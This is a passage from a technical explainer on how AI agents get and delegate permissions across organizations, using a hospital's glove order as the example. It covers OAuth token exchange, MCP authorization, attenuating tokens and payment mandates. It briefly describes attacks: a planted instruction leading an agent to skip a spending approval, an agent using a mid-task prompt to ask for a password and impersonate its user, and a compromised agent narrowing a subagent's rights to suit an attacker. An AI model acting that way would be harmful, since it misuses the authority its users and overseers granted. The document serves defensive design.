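Switching to OAuth does not automatically narrow an agent's access. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that organizations have always struggled to grant narrow permissions. They expect agents to make the consequences worse, because an agent tries many routes to its goal and may pick up forgotten credentials. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. They admit that consumers will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

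### Token exchange and the actor field

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses the gloves and hands the order to a second program, the ordering agent. If the ordering agent used the purchasing agent's token, the two would be indistinguishable. With token exchange, the ordering agent sends the token it received to the authorization server and requests a new one. The request contains a subject token, which identifies the person the agent is acting for, and may contain an actor token, which identifies the ordering agent. The request can also specify a narrower scope and the service where the agent will use the new token.

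If the server agrees to delegation, the new token keeps the manager as its subject and gains an actor field, "act":

```json
"sub": "manager@hospital-a.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://hospital-a.example/ordering",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://hospital-a.example/purchasing" }
}
```

The outermost entry identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the request has no actor token, the server can't issue a token that shows delegation, so whoever holds the new token impersonates the manager. Another field in the manager's token, "may_act", can identify in advance who may become an actor.

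Supplier B may not use the nested entries to check the delegation chain. Jones and colleagues let B base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". Suppose B has blocked the purchasing agent after a series of bad orders. The ordering agent can still present a token with the purchasing agent's name inside it, and under the standard B may not refuse it on that ground. The entries also omit what each actor was allowed to do, so B can't confirm that authority only shrank along the way, which is Reece's first requirement. B has to rely on the authorization server to have enforced that.

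Two drafts propose ways to make the chain more useful. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a delegation path over several exchanges, and they define six profiles that differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent actors across token types. The sample tokens here have this problem, since the agent is listed as the client in one and as the actor in the other.

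An exchange can also grant more than the agent needs. If a request lists several scopes and several services, the agent is asking for every combination:

rights = scopes × services

An agent that needs to order from supplier B but only read prices at supplier D might request {orders:create, prices:read} for {B, D}. That request covers both actions at both suppliers, including ordering from D. A separate request for each supplier would avoid this.

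Cancelling the original token may not help either. Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, so the ordering agent's token can keep working after the purchasing agent's token is cancelled.

### Redeeming a grant at another organization

So far, supplier B's authorization server has recorded the permission and issued the tokens, and the manager has needed an account there. A hospital with 300 suppliers would rather record the permission once, on its own authorization server, but supplier B's order system accepts only tokens from supplier B's server.

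For this case, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method that *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) specifies. The agent starts with a token from the hospital's server.

1. The agent finds out which authorization server protects supplier B's order system.
2. It takes its token to the hospital's server and asks for a grant addressed to B's server.
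3. The hospital's server checks the request against its own rules and returns a signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to B's server.
5. B's server verifies the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
6. The agent orders the gloves with that access token.

The hospital decides whether to vouch for the agent, and the supplier decides what the agent may do in its own systems. If the supplier's server already has the hospital's public key, it doesn't have to contact the hospital when the agent arrives.

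The method therefore depends on trust that the two organizations set up beforehand. Supplier B must have the public key of hospital A's server and must have decided to accept grants signed with it. B's software can fetch the key from an address that hospital A publishes, but someone still has to confirm that the address really belongs to hospital A. B should also limit which grants it accepts under that key. For example, it should reject a grant signed by hospital A that names a manager at hospital C.

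The servers must also agree on names and meanings. The hospital may know the manager as "jdoe" and the supplier as customer contact 4417. Either server can translate the name, but the supplier's server must reject a grant whose subject it can't identify. The hospital's server can remove details the supplier doesn't need, and must check that the agent isn't asking for more than its original token allowed. Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't specify a format for the translated fields. If "purchase" includes leasing equipment at the hospital but not at the supplier, the permission will be wrong even though every signature is valid.

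The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could redeem it. The draft's example grant expires after 60 seconds, and B's server can further reduce the risk by accepting each grant only once or requiring the agent to authenticate. B's server should not give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for fetching new access tokens, because the agent could then keep ordering after the hospital had withdrawn its permission. Without a refresh token, the agent has to ask the hospital's server for a new grant, which the hospital can refuse.

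This is the most mature of the cross-organization tools. In August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard. The IETF write-up reports strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is a special version for organizations that already share a login system. Many companies let staff sign in to outside services with their work account. If supplier B accepts the hospital's logins this way, the agent can exchange proof of the manager's login for a grant without the manager having to log in again. Kasselman and colleagues expect companies to use this version mainly to connect the online services they subscribe to.

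Cross App Access, a feature built on this grant, moves authorization from the individual to the organization, according to *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) by Auth0, a company that sells login services. An administrator at the hospital decides once that the purchasing agent may connect to supplier B, so the manager doesn't see a consent screen. The resulting token shows B that the manager logged in and that the hospital's policy allows the connection, but the manager may never have seen a request to buy gloves.

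### The rules for MCP servers

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. If supplier B offers its order system as an MCP server, the relevant rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which is part of the specification released on 28 July 2026 and is still in force. In November the maintainers announced a new schedule of two releases a year and were still planning the next release (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities for future releases.

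The rules are a subset of OAuth, with some optional parts made compulsory. An agent can start with only the address of the order system. Its first request fails because it has no token, and the reply shows where to find the authorization server and which scopes the agent needs. The agent must then name the order system in its token request, and the order system must refuse any token that was not issued for it. The agent must also use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

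A further check protects agents that deal with many authorization servers. A dishonest server could try to make the agent send it a code that an honest server had issued. To prevent this, the agent records the name of the server it expects to reply before it opens the manager's browser, then compares that name, character by character, with the one in the reply. The Agentic AI Foundation believes the July changes make it less likely that one party will accept credentials that belong to a different relationship. But servers don't yet have to include their name in the reply. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the agent proceeds without the check. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to close this gap.

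If the agent needs another permission halfway through, say to cancel an order, the order system replies with the missing scope and the agent can ask for a larger token. It should request the old scopes together with the new one:

*S*(new) = *S*(old) ∪ *S*(required)

This spares the manager repeated consent screens, but the token accumulates permissions with every step. An agent that cancelled one order on Monday may still be able to cancel orders on Thursday.

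The largest gap is that authorization in MCP is optional, so a supplier can run a server that accepts requests from anyone and still comply with the protocol. Kalyanasundaram reports that many community-built servers left authentication to the environment they ran in, so many calls were effectively anonymous.

### Callers that have never registered

An authorization server needs information about "hospital A's purchasing agent" before it can ask the manager to approve the agent. OAuth traditionally required the agent's developer to register with each server in advance, which doesn't suit an agent that may need to order from a supplier it found the day before.

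MCP first relied on dynamic registration, in which the agent's software registers itself. The Model Context Protocol blog describes two problems with this method. Each copy of a program usually received its own identifier, so an administrator might find thousands of records for one application. Anyone could also flood the server's database, because writing to it required no login. The July specification deprecated the method, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) schedule allows its removal in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

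The replacement is a client ID metadata document, which Parecki and Smith are developing in the IETF's OAuth group (*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, 2026). Hospital A puts a small file on its website with the agent's name and the addresses where a server may send codes. The file's web address then serves as the agent's identifier at every supplier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server downloads the file, checks that the identifier in it exactly matches the file's web address, and shows the agent's name on the consent screen.

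How much this proves depends on where the codes go. If the file lists only an address at hospital-a.example, the code goes to the hospital even if an impostor copies the identifier. But an agent on the manager's laptop usually receives its code at "localhost", meaning the laptop itself, so any program on that laptop can present the hospital's identifier and collect the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves. It requires the consent screen to show the destination, recommends an extra warning for localhost, and allows servers to accept only documents from chosen domains.

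The file can also list public keys that the agent can use to authenticate itself. Even then, the supplier only knows that the caller belongs to whoever controls the website, so the first-contact problem remains.

### One order, many internal services

After accepting the order, supplier B's system may call separate services for stock, invoices and delivery. Passing the agent's access token to all of them would leave copies in many places. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds the token in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. The MCP rules forbid a server from passing a token it receives on to another service. Doing so can also make the server a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

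A transaction token avoids this. Supplier B exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that contains the details of this one order, such as the amount, the caller's network address and a unique transaction number. The invoice service can still see who ordered what. Someone who steals this token can't use it as an access token, attach it to another order or raise the amount.

Transaction tokens protect the order after supplier B has accepted it, but they don't help B decide whether to accept it. The token contains the amount the agent asked for and doesn't show whether the hospital approved that amount.

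### Approval during a task

Suppose the usual gloves are out of stock and the only alternative costs 6,200 euros. The agent asks the manager in its chat window, the manager clicks "Approve", and the agent sends the larger order. Supplier B can't see the click. It receives only the agent's message, which would look the same if the agent had misread the answer or if a planted instruction had led it to skip the question.

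Kasselman and colleagues therefore specify that a click in the agent's own interface is not itself an authorization and must lead to a grant from the authorization server. They suggest a protocol called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), in which the agent asks the authorization server for approval and the server contacts the manager directly, for example through an app on the manager's phone. The manager's answer goes back to the server without passing through the agent, so the agent can't forge it. The server then issues a token or refuses.

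The resulting token is still only as specific as the details it contains. If it just permits orders, the manager's consent to one purchase of 6,200 euros covers any other purchase until the token expires. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA requires the client to start the process, which fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises during execution. They expect more design work may be needed. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards, is developing a separate profile for approval requests.

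More approvals don't always make an agent safer. Fisher and Galluzzo compare frequent requests to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. An agent that asks twenty times a day may teach the manager to click "allow" without reading. One possible remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a planned series of actions that a person approves all at once. They also warn about MCP's feature for asking the user for more information during a task, because an agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The MCP specification advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

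### Coarse scopes and busy servers

The 5,000-euro limit is still missing from the token. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add it by replacing a single-word scope such as "orders:create" with structured fields for the product (gloves), the maximum amount (5,000 euros) and the supplier. Fisher and Galluzzo present the extension as an answer to static, coarse scopes. It works only if supplier B's software can interpret the fields and enforces them. Supplier B must also track the total ordered with each token, because two orders of 3,000 euros would each be within the limit but together exceed it.

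Another approach is to keep the token's permissions broad and make the detailed decision when the request arrives. Olivier (2026), who co-chairs the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group and works for an authorization vendor, describes a profile for MCP in which the server consults a separate policy service before it runs a tool. The policy service receives the user, the agent, the tool and its arguments, which here would include the amount. According to Olivier, OAuth scopes can't determine whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments for this user. Supplier B could use such a service to enforce the hospital's limit, but the hospital would first have to tell B the limit.

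The authorization server is a bottleneck too. To let a helper spend 500 euros, the purchasing agent must request a narrower token from the server, because changing its own token would break the signature. This is no burden for a few orders a day, but an agent that starts a hundred helpers needs a hundred exchanges, and if the server is down, none of them can start. Some other token designs let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server.

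### The case for reusing standards

Despite these gaps, Kasselman and colleagues argue against designing something new for agents. They say many groups are working in isolation and reinventing existing mechanisms, which leads to incompatible products and wastes decades of experience with attacks. Fisher and Galluzzo similarly argue that most of the failures they describe are old ones, and that OAuth and short-lived credentials could prevent many of them today. Several of these writers have a commercial interest, since Okta, Ping Identity and Kalyanasundaram's employer WSO2 all sell identity software, but the argument still holds. A supplier that already runs an OAuth server can give agents separate, expiring, limited tokens without waiting for a new standard, and that alone would be a large improvement on a shared password.

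The case for existing standards is weaker when the two organizations have no prior relationship. Kalyanasundaram wants new mechanisms only as a last resort, where existing standards can't meet a need, but proposes a different design for organizations that share no identity provider. The agent would carry a signed credential that supplier B can check locally. A hospital and a supplier with a long-term contract can exchange server keys when they sign it and use OAuth chaining from then on, but a hospital that needs gloves today from a new supplier has no such arrangement.

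## Can an agent pass on only part of its permission?

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a subagent to collect glove prices but not to order anything. With OAuth token exchange, the purchasing agent has to contact the authorization server for each handover. Other designs let it narrow its own token without contacting anyone, which security engineers call attenuation. Supplier B can then check, from the tokens alone, that nobody in the chain passed on more authority than they had.

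### Access lists and capabilities

Many services use access lists, which record who may use each resource. Supplier B's list for glove orders might contain hospital A's purchasing agent and hospital C's manager. If A's agent creates a subagent, the subagent isn't on the list, so B turns it away until someone adds it. Few people would bother to add a subagent that exists for 30 seconds. More likely, the subagent uses its parent's login, which permits far more than it needs.

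A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries permission to use it. Supplier B checks the token and doesn't need to have heard of the subagent. An access list instead records every agent that may use a resource, so B can easily see who may order gloves and remove someone. Capabilities are held by the agents themselves, which makes them easier to pass on, but B can't list everyone who holds one. They also give some protection against the confused deputy problem, because an agent can use the permission that came with its task instead of having broad rights of its own.

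The idea dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* described computers that run several programs at once and keep a list of capabilities for each one. Each capability names an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The operating system maintains the list, so a program can't add capabilities to its own list.

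A hospital and a supplier have no common operating system, so cryptography has to make the capabilities unforgeable. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system from the 1990s, does this with signatures. It grants permissions directly to public keys. Suppose hospital A grants the purchasing agent's key the permissions *P*₁ for the period *V*₁, and the agent grants a subagent's key the permissions *P*₂ for the period *V*₂. The subagent then has

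*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ during *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂

An agent that tries to grant more than it has achieves nothing, because the excess drops out of the intersection.

### Macaroons and their shared secret

Systems like SPKI/SDSI found little use in cloud services. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Macaroons* that these systems took too many resources to run, were too complex, or depended too much on coordination between organizations. They designed macaroons to be as lightweight and simple as web cookies while still letting holders narrow what their tokens permit.

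A macaroon relies on HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key *K* as well as a message *m*. Anyone with the key can compute HMAC(*K*, *m*), and nobody can feasibly do so without it. Unlike a signature, an HMAC value is checked with the same key that made it.

Suppose supplier B issues a macaroon to the hospital's agent. B chooses a root key *K* and an identifier *id*, then adds two restrictions, *c*₁ = "product is gloves" and *c*₂ = "amount is at most 5,000 euros":

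*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)
*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *c*₂)

Each result serves as the key for the next step. The agent receives *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and only the final value, *t*₂. To make a token for its subagent, it adds *c*₃ = "quotes only" and computes

*t*₃ = HMAC(*t*₂, *c*₃)

The subagent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and *t*₃. It can't drop *c*₃, because that would require *t*₂, which it can't feasibly compute from *t*₃. When the subagent requests a quote, supplier B uses *id* to find *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *t*₃. It then checks that the request satisfies all three restrictions. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post on the cloud company Fly.io's website, implements the hash check in nine lines of Python, but says that people talk about macaroons more than they implement them.

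A restriction can also require fresh proof from a third party, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. For example, Supplier B could issue a macaroon that works only with a confirmation from the hospital's budget office.

Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one. Verification requires *K*, which is enough to compute *t*₀ and build a token without any restrictions. This does no harm if supplier B both issues and checks the macaroon, since B already controls access to its own order system. But in the glove order, the permission comes from hospital A. If the hospital chose *K* and gave it to supplier B, B could produce a token for 50,000 euros that the hospital never approved. If the hospital gave the same key to 300 suppliers, any of them could forge the hospital's orders to all the others. A separate key for each supplier would prevent that, but the token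 still couldn't prove in a dispute that the hospital approved the order, because the supplier could have made it too.

Birgisson and colleagues write that macaroons' only real advantages over systems like SPKI/SDSI are efficiency and ease of adoption. They also outline a public-key variant.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, keeps the chain but replaces the keyed hashes with signatures. The hospital writes its permission into a first block, generates a new key pair (*sk*₁, *pk*₁) and signs the block together with *pk*₁. It gives the agent the signed block and *sk*₁. To narrow the permission, the agent adds a second block, generates another key pair and signs with *sk*₁:

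*s*₀ = Sign(*sk*(hospital), block₀, *pk*₁)
*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*₁, block₁, *pk*₂)

The agent then passes on both blocks and *sk*₂, but keeps *sk*₁ to itself. Supplier B verifies *s*₀ with the hospital's public key and *s*₁ with *pk*₁. B receives at most the last private key in the chain, which would let it narrow the token further but not widen it or forge the hospital's permission.

A Biscuit usually works as a bearer token. Its restrictions are written in a version of Datalog, a logic programming language. They can set detailed conditions, but supplier B needs a logic engine to evaluate them.

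UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) also uses public-key signatures and lets a token's holder narrow its permissions. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes UCAN as a good fit for "web3" applications that already use decentralized identifiers, but criticizes it for nesting each token inside the next, which makes the size grow with the square of the chain's length.

### Six rules for a chain of tokens

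*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an IETF draft published in June, applies these ideas to agents and builds on OAuth. Each token lists the tools an agent may call, the limits on each tool's arguments and the public key of the token's holder. The hospital's authorization server signs the first token, and each holder signs the next one. Supplier B receives the whole chain with a request and can check it with only one key it already holds, the hospital's trust anchor.

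For each token (the child) and the token directly above it (the parent), B checks five rules. The sixth applies to the request itself. In simplified notation:

1. **Authority to delegate:** issuer(child) = fingerprint(holder key of parent). The child's signature must also verify with that key, so only the holder of a token can derive another from it.
2. **Depth:** depth(child) = depth(parent) + 1 ≤ maximum(parent). The child may lower the maximum but not raise it.
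3. **Lifetime:** now < expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent). The child's issue date also can't be earlier than its parent's.
4. **Scope:** *C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent), where *C*(*T*) is the set of tool calls that token *T* permits.
5. **Cryptographic link:** parent hash in child = H(parent).
6. **Proof of possession:** Verify(holder key of last token, request, signature) = true.

The hash required by the fifth rule ties the subagent's token to one particular parent, which the first four rules might not do. Suppose the purchasing agent holds two similar grants, one for the surgical wards and one for the outpatient clinic, and uses the surgical grant to make a token for its subagent. Without the hash, the subagent could present that token with the clinic's grant and might still satisfy the first four rules. Its permissions would be no wider, but the request would count towards the wrong task and rest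 on the wrong approval.

B checks the fourth rule by comparing the names of the tools and then the limits on each argument. It can't list every permitted call, because a limit of 5,000 euros allows too many different amounts. If a token limits any of a tool's arguments, a call to that tool must contain exactly the arguments the token lists. So if a hospital limits the product and the amount but forgets the delivery address, B will refuse any order that includes an address. This is inconvenient, but it forces the hospital to consider the address, and the hospital can then permit only its own.

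### One chain, checked at the supplier

The hospital's server gives the purchasing agent a token that allows quotes and orders for 60 minutes. The purchasing agent gives a quote agent a token that allows only quotes, for 20 minutes. The quote agent then tries to give a helper permission to order as well.

| | Purchasing agent's token | Quote agent's token | Helper's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Hospital A's server | Purchasing agent | Quote agent |
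| Depth | 0 (maximum 2) | 1 (maximum 2) | 2 (maximum 2) |
| Valid | 09:00 to 10:00 | 09:10 to 09:30 | 09:12 to 09:25 |
| Quotes | Gloves | Gloves | Gloves |
| Orders | Gloves, up to 5,000 euros | None | Gloves, up to 500 euros |

At 09:15 supplier B receives a quote request from the quote agent and an order from the helper. For both, B first verifies the purchasing agent's token with its stored copy of the hospital's public key. It then checks the rest of each chain in order.

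| Rule | Quote agent's token, compared with purchasing agent's | Helper's token, compared with quote agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to delegate | The purchasing agent's key signed it: pass | The quote agent's key signed it: pass |
| Depth | 1 = 0 + 1 and 1 ≤ 2: pass | 2 = 1 + 1 and 2 ≤ 2: pass |
| Lifetime | 09:15 < 09:30 ≤ 10:00: pass | 09:15 < 09:25 ≤ 09:30: pass |
| Scope | {quote} ⊆ {quote, order}: pass | {quote, order} ⊄ {quote}: refuse |
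| Cryptographic link | The hash matches the purchasing agent's token: pass | Not reached |
| Proof of possession | The quote agent's key signed the request: pass | Not reached |

B sends the quote and refuses the order, without calling the hospital. It compares each token with the one directly above it, and the quote agent had no permission to order anything. The order therefore fails even though the helper asked for only 500 euros and the hospital had approved 5,000. B would refuse the helper's chain even for a quote, because one token that grants more than the one above it makes the whole chain invalid. SPKI/SDSI would have ignored the excess permission and allowed the quote.

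To place an order, the purchasing agent presents its own token and signs the order. B must then make two checks that the six rules don't cover. The token limits the amount in the agent's request, so B must check that it will invoice that same amount. B must also guard against copied requests, as it would with any signed request. Each request contains a timestamp, which Niyikiza recommends accepting if it is no more than about 30 seconds early or late. A copy could still arrive within that window, so for actions with lasting effects, such as orders, the draft requires B to remember request identifiers and refuse repeats.

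The signed request names the intended recipient only if the parties require it. B should require it, because otherwise another supplier that trusts the hospital and uses the same tool names could accept a copied order. Using full web addresses as tool names also helps prevent this.

B learns little from the tokens about who is asking. Niyikiza leaves out the usual subject field because nothing in the scheme would enforce it and any agent in the chain could write anything there. B knows that the hospital's server started the chain and that each link was signed with the right key, but not whether the quote agent belongs to the hospital or to a contractor.

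A single token typically takes up 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of two or more often exceeds the 4 to 8 KB that common proxies allow for a request's headers. Niyikiza suggests putting the chain in the body of the request, but the draft doesn't specify how, so the hospital and the supplier would have to agree on a method.

### Parent tokens stay valid

Shortly after the draft appeared, Madden (2026) asked on the OAuth working group's mailing list why it didn't simply use macaroons. When an agent adds a restriction to a macaroon, it passes on the new hash and withholds the old one, so the recipient can't go back to the broader token. In Niyikiza's design, the quote agent receives a complete copy of the purchasing agent's token, because B needs to see it. Madden asked what would stop the quote agent from presenting only that broader token.

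Niyikiza (2026) replied that the quote agent lacks the purchasing agent's private key and so can't sign a request under the broader token. The broader token deliberately stays valid because the purchasing agent may need to create more subagents or place the order itself. Niyikiza's tokens are meant to cross organizational boundaries, so the checker should not need a shared secret, as it would with macaroons.

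This answers the objection as long as every agent keeps its own key. If the purchasing agent and the quote agent share a process and a key, the quote agent can use both tokens, so narrowing its permission doesn't restrict it. Niyikiza acknowledges that the design assumes separate keys and lacks the macaroon's protection against returning to the broader permission.

The scope rule is the newest part of the design, and Niyikiza is still verifying it formally. An automated search of cases with up to eight limits and eight values found none in which the rule let a token widen its parent's authority. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a working implementation. The draft is an individual submission rather than the work of an IETF group, and the June version expires on 17 December 2026.

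### How much do the checks cost?

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, builds on Biscuit. It adds a way to look up an agent's key and rules for attaching tokens to MCP and A2A messages. When the work is done, the agent can also append a signed report of the result and the cost. Prakash points out that this report is only the agent's own claim unless someone else countersigns it. For a single handover, AIP uses a simple signed JWT instead of a Biscuit.

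| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the JWT for a single handover | 356 bytes |
| Size of a chain with five delegations | 2,196 to 2,448 bytes |
| Time to verify the JWT | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Time to verify a chain with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Time added to one MCP call by the JWT | 0.22 ms |
| Time added to a task shared by two agents | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms (0.086%) |

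In the two-agent task, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) accounted for almost all of the time. Prakash ran everything on one laptop and repeated that task only ten times, so the exact figures will differ elsewhere. But the gap is about a thousandfold, which is large enough to conclude that checking signatures takes far less time than running a model.

The security test is weaker evidence. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each: using a tool outside the delegated scope, exceeding the permitted depth, presenting an expired token, checking a token against the wrong key, leaving out the reason for a delegation, and altering a token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs rejected 400, but did not stop the attacks that exceeded the permitted depth or left out the reason.

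Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks. A plain JWT has no depth limit and no required field for reasons, so it could not have passed those two tests. Repeating a test 100 times shows that the software behaves consistently, but it doesn't reveal attacks that its designer overlooked. Prakash also didn't compare AIP with OAuth, but lists that as a next step. Prakash says AIP tokens don't prevent someone from reusing a copy before it expires, so the connection has to provide that protection.

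### Competing proposals

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes something similar, called Delegation Capability Tokens, for handing tasks from one agent to another. According to Prakash, these tokens build on macaroons, but DeepMind has released neither a protocol nor an implementation.

Several IETF drafts address the same problem as Niyikiza's. The closest is *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026). Asor proposes it as a solution to Reece's first requirement, that authority can only narrow. As in Niyikiza's draft, the tokens form a chain that a supplier can check offline. Asor's tokens can also refer to a list of withdrawn tokens, which B can store in advance, whereas Niyikiza leaves the withdrawal of individual tokens to other documents. Asor wants the two designs to converge. The September version expires on 7 March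 2027.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) gives the example of a car rental. A person's assistant hires another company's booking agent to contact the rental service. The assistant may read bookings, create bookings and authorize payments, but it gives the booking agent permission only to read and create bookings. The delegation chain can also contain conditions about the person, such as having held a credential for at least 90 days. An agent may raise this minimum to 180 days but not lower it to 30. A trusted issuer provides a signed yes or no on whether the person meets the condition, so the rental service doesn't learn the credential's actual age. The August version of the paper expires on 4 March 2027, and a newer version already exists.

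The draft *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the authorization server check and sign every handover. It recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation. Agents can't narrow a token's permissions offline, but the server can refuse any handover. The draft's March version expired on 18 September 2026.

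All four IETF drafts are proposals by individuals, and their tokens are not interchangeable. A supplier that adopted one today would risk choosing a draft that never becomes a standard.

### When is one permission narrower than another?

All of these designs require supplier B to determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for amounts, since 500 is less than 5,000, but harder for products. If the purchasing agent's token permits "examination gloves" and the subagent's permits "nitrile gloves, size M", a nurse would recognize the second permission as narrower, but B's software would treat them as two unrelated pieces of text.

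Hassan accepts only permissions that match character for character, so B would refuse the subagent's token. This rule is strict, but every supplier's software will give the same result. Asor allows names with several levels, so that "supplies.gloves.\*" includes "supplies.gloves.nitrile". This is more convenient, but the hospital's token would also cover anything that B later adds under "supplies.gloves".

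Niyikiza defines nine kinds of limit and fixed rules for which can replace which. If the purchasing agent may buy nitrile or latex gloves, it can pass on permission for nitrile alone, but not for "anything except latex", because that would include vinyl. B must refuse any combination that the rules don't list. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit has to supply a comparison that always finishes, gives the same answer in all software and never accepts a wider permission. Such a comparison may sometimes refuse a permission that is narrower. That is better than accepting a wider one, although a hospital whose valid orders keep failing may be tempted to issue broader tokens.

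### Who chooses the limits?

The six rules ensure that no token permits more than the first one. They can't show that the first one was right. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that allows sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. The earlier "orders:create" token loses the hospital's limits in the same way. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a system violates:

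effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the person approved

Some systems use a language model to choose the permissions that fit a task. If the model grants overly broad permissions, attenuation prevents later agents from expanding them but doesn't remove the excess.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it does the task. To find the cheapest gloves, the purchasing agent could compare published prices, or it could send the hospital's purchase history to an outside analysis service, which would require permission to share that history. A system that only trims permissions to fit the chosen plan would grant that permission even if comparing published prices worked just as well. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a plan that fits the permissions they already have.

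Niyikiza notes that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can obey every rule and still narrow its subagent's permission in a way that suits the attacker. For instance, it could let the subagent order only the most expensive brand of gloves.

### Valid tokens can add up to too much

As with Rich Authorization Requests, the limit of 5,000 euros applies to each order separately. Niyikiza's tokens don't restrict how often an agent uses them, so ten orders at that limit within the hour would all pass. AIP doesn't solve this either, because its budget is a ceiling for one token and the verifier doesn't track spending.

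Delegation makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose the purchasing agent gives two subagents permission to spend 3,000 euros each. Each token is narrower than its parent, but together they allow 6,000 euros. None of the six rules compares the two tokens, and Asor leaves any limit on the number of subagents to the issuer's systems.

To enforce a total, someone has to keep a running record. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last 3,000 euros. Supplier B can do this for orders placed with B. If the subagents buy from different suppliers, though, only the hospital could keep the total, and each supplier would have to contact it before accepting an order, which these tokens were designed to avoid. Alternatively, the hospital could divide the budget in advance and issue a separate token for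 each supplier, but the money for one supplier might run out while the money for another goes unused.

Failed connections complicate the count further. If an order times out, the agent can't tell whether B received it. B can recognize a second attempt that has the same identifier, but the agent may instead split the order into two smaller ones, which B can't recognize as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping the original amount reserved until the supplier confirms what happened to the first order.

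## How can a shop or bank check that a purchase was authorized?

When a purchase involves payment, the buyer and its bank need evidence as well as the seller. Suppose hospital A pays supplier B for the gloves by card. B wants proof that the purchasing manager approved this order, because the hospital could dispute the charge later. The hospital's bank wants proof that the manager approved this amount for this seller. The manager wants to be sure that neither the agent nor B can make the approval cover a larger purchase.

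Card payments were built for people who click "buy" themselves, and they lack a standard way to share evidence of what a customer allowed an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information.

### Two mandates for one order

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill this gap. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026. It uses mandates, signed records of what the payer approved. Each purchase has two mandates, so that the seller and the payment companies each receive only the details they need.

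| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it | Supplier B | The bank or wallet, the card network and B's payment processor |
| Contents for a finished order | The order as B signed it, and a hash of it | The same hash, the seller, the amount and the payment method |
| Possible limits if the payer is absent | Sellers, products and quantities | Sellers, amounts, payment methods, dates and a total budget |

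A hash ties the mandates to the purchase. B first signs the finished order, and the agent then computes

*h* = H(order signed by B)

and puts *h* into both mandates. If someone attaches the manager's payment approval to a different order, the hashes differ and the payment processor must refuse. The bank learns the amount and the seller but not which products the hospital bought. To prevent anyone from discovering the products by hashing likely orders, AP2 requires B to use a signature method that adds randomness.

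### When the manager is present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the purchase step by step. The "credential provider" is the bank, wallet or other service that holds the hospital's payment details.

1. The agent fills a basket at supplier B, and B signs the finished order.
2. The agent asks the credential provider for the available payment methods and chooses one.
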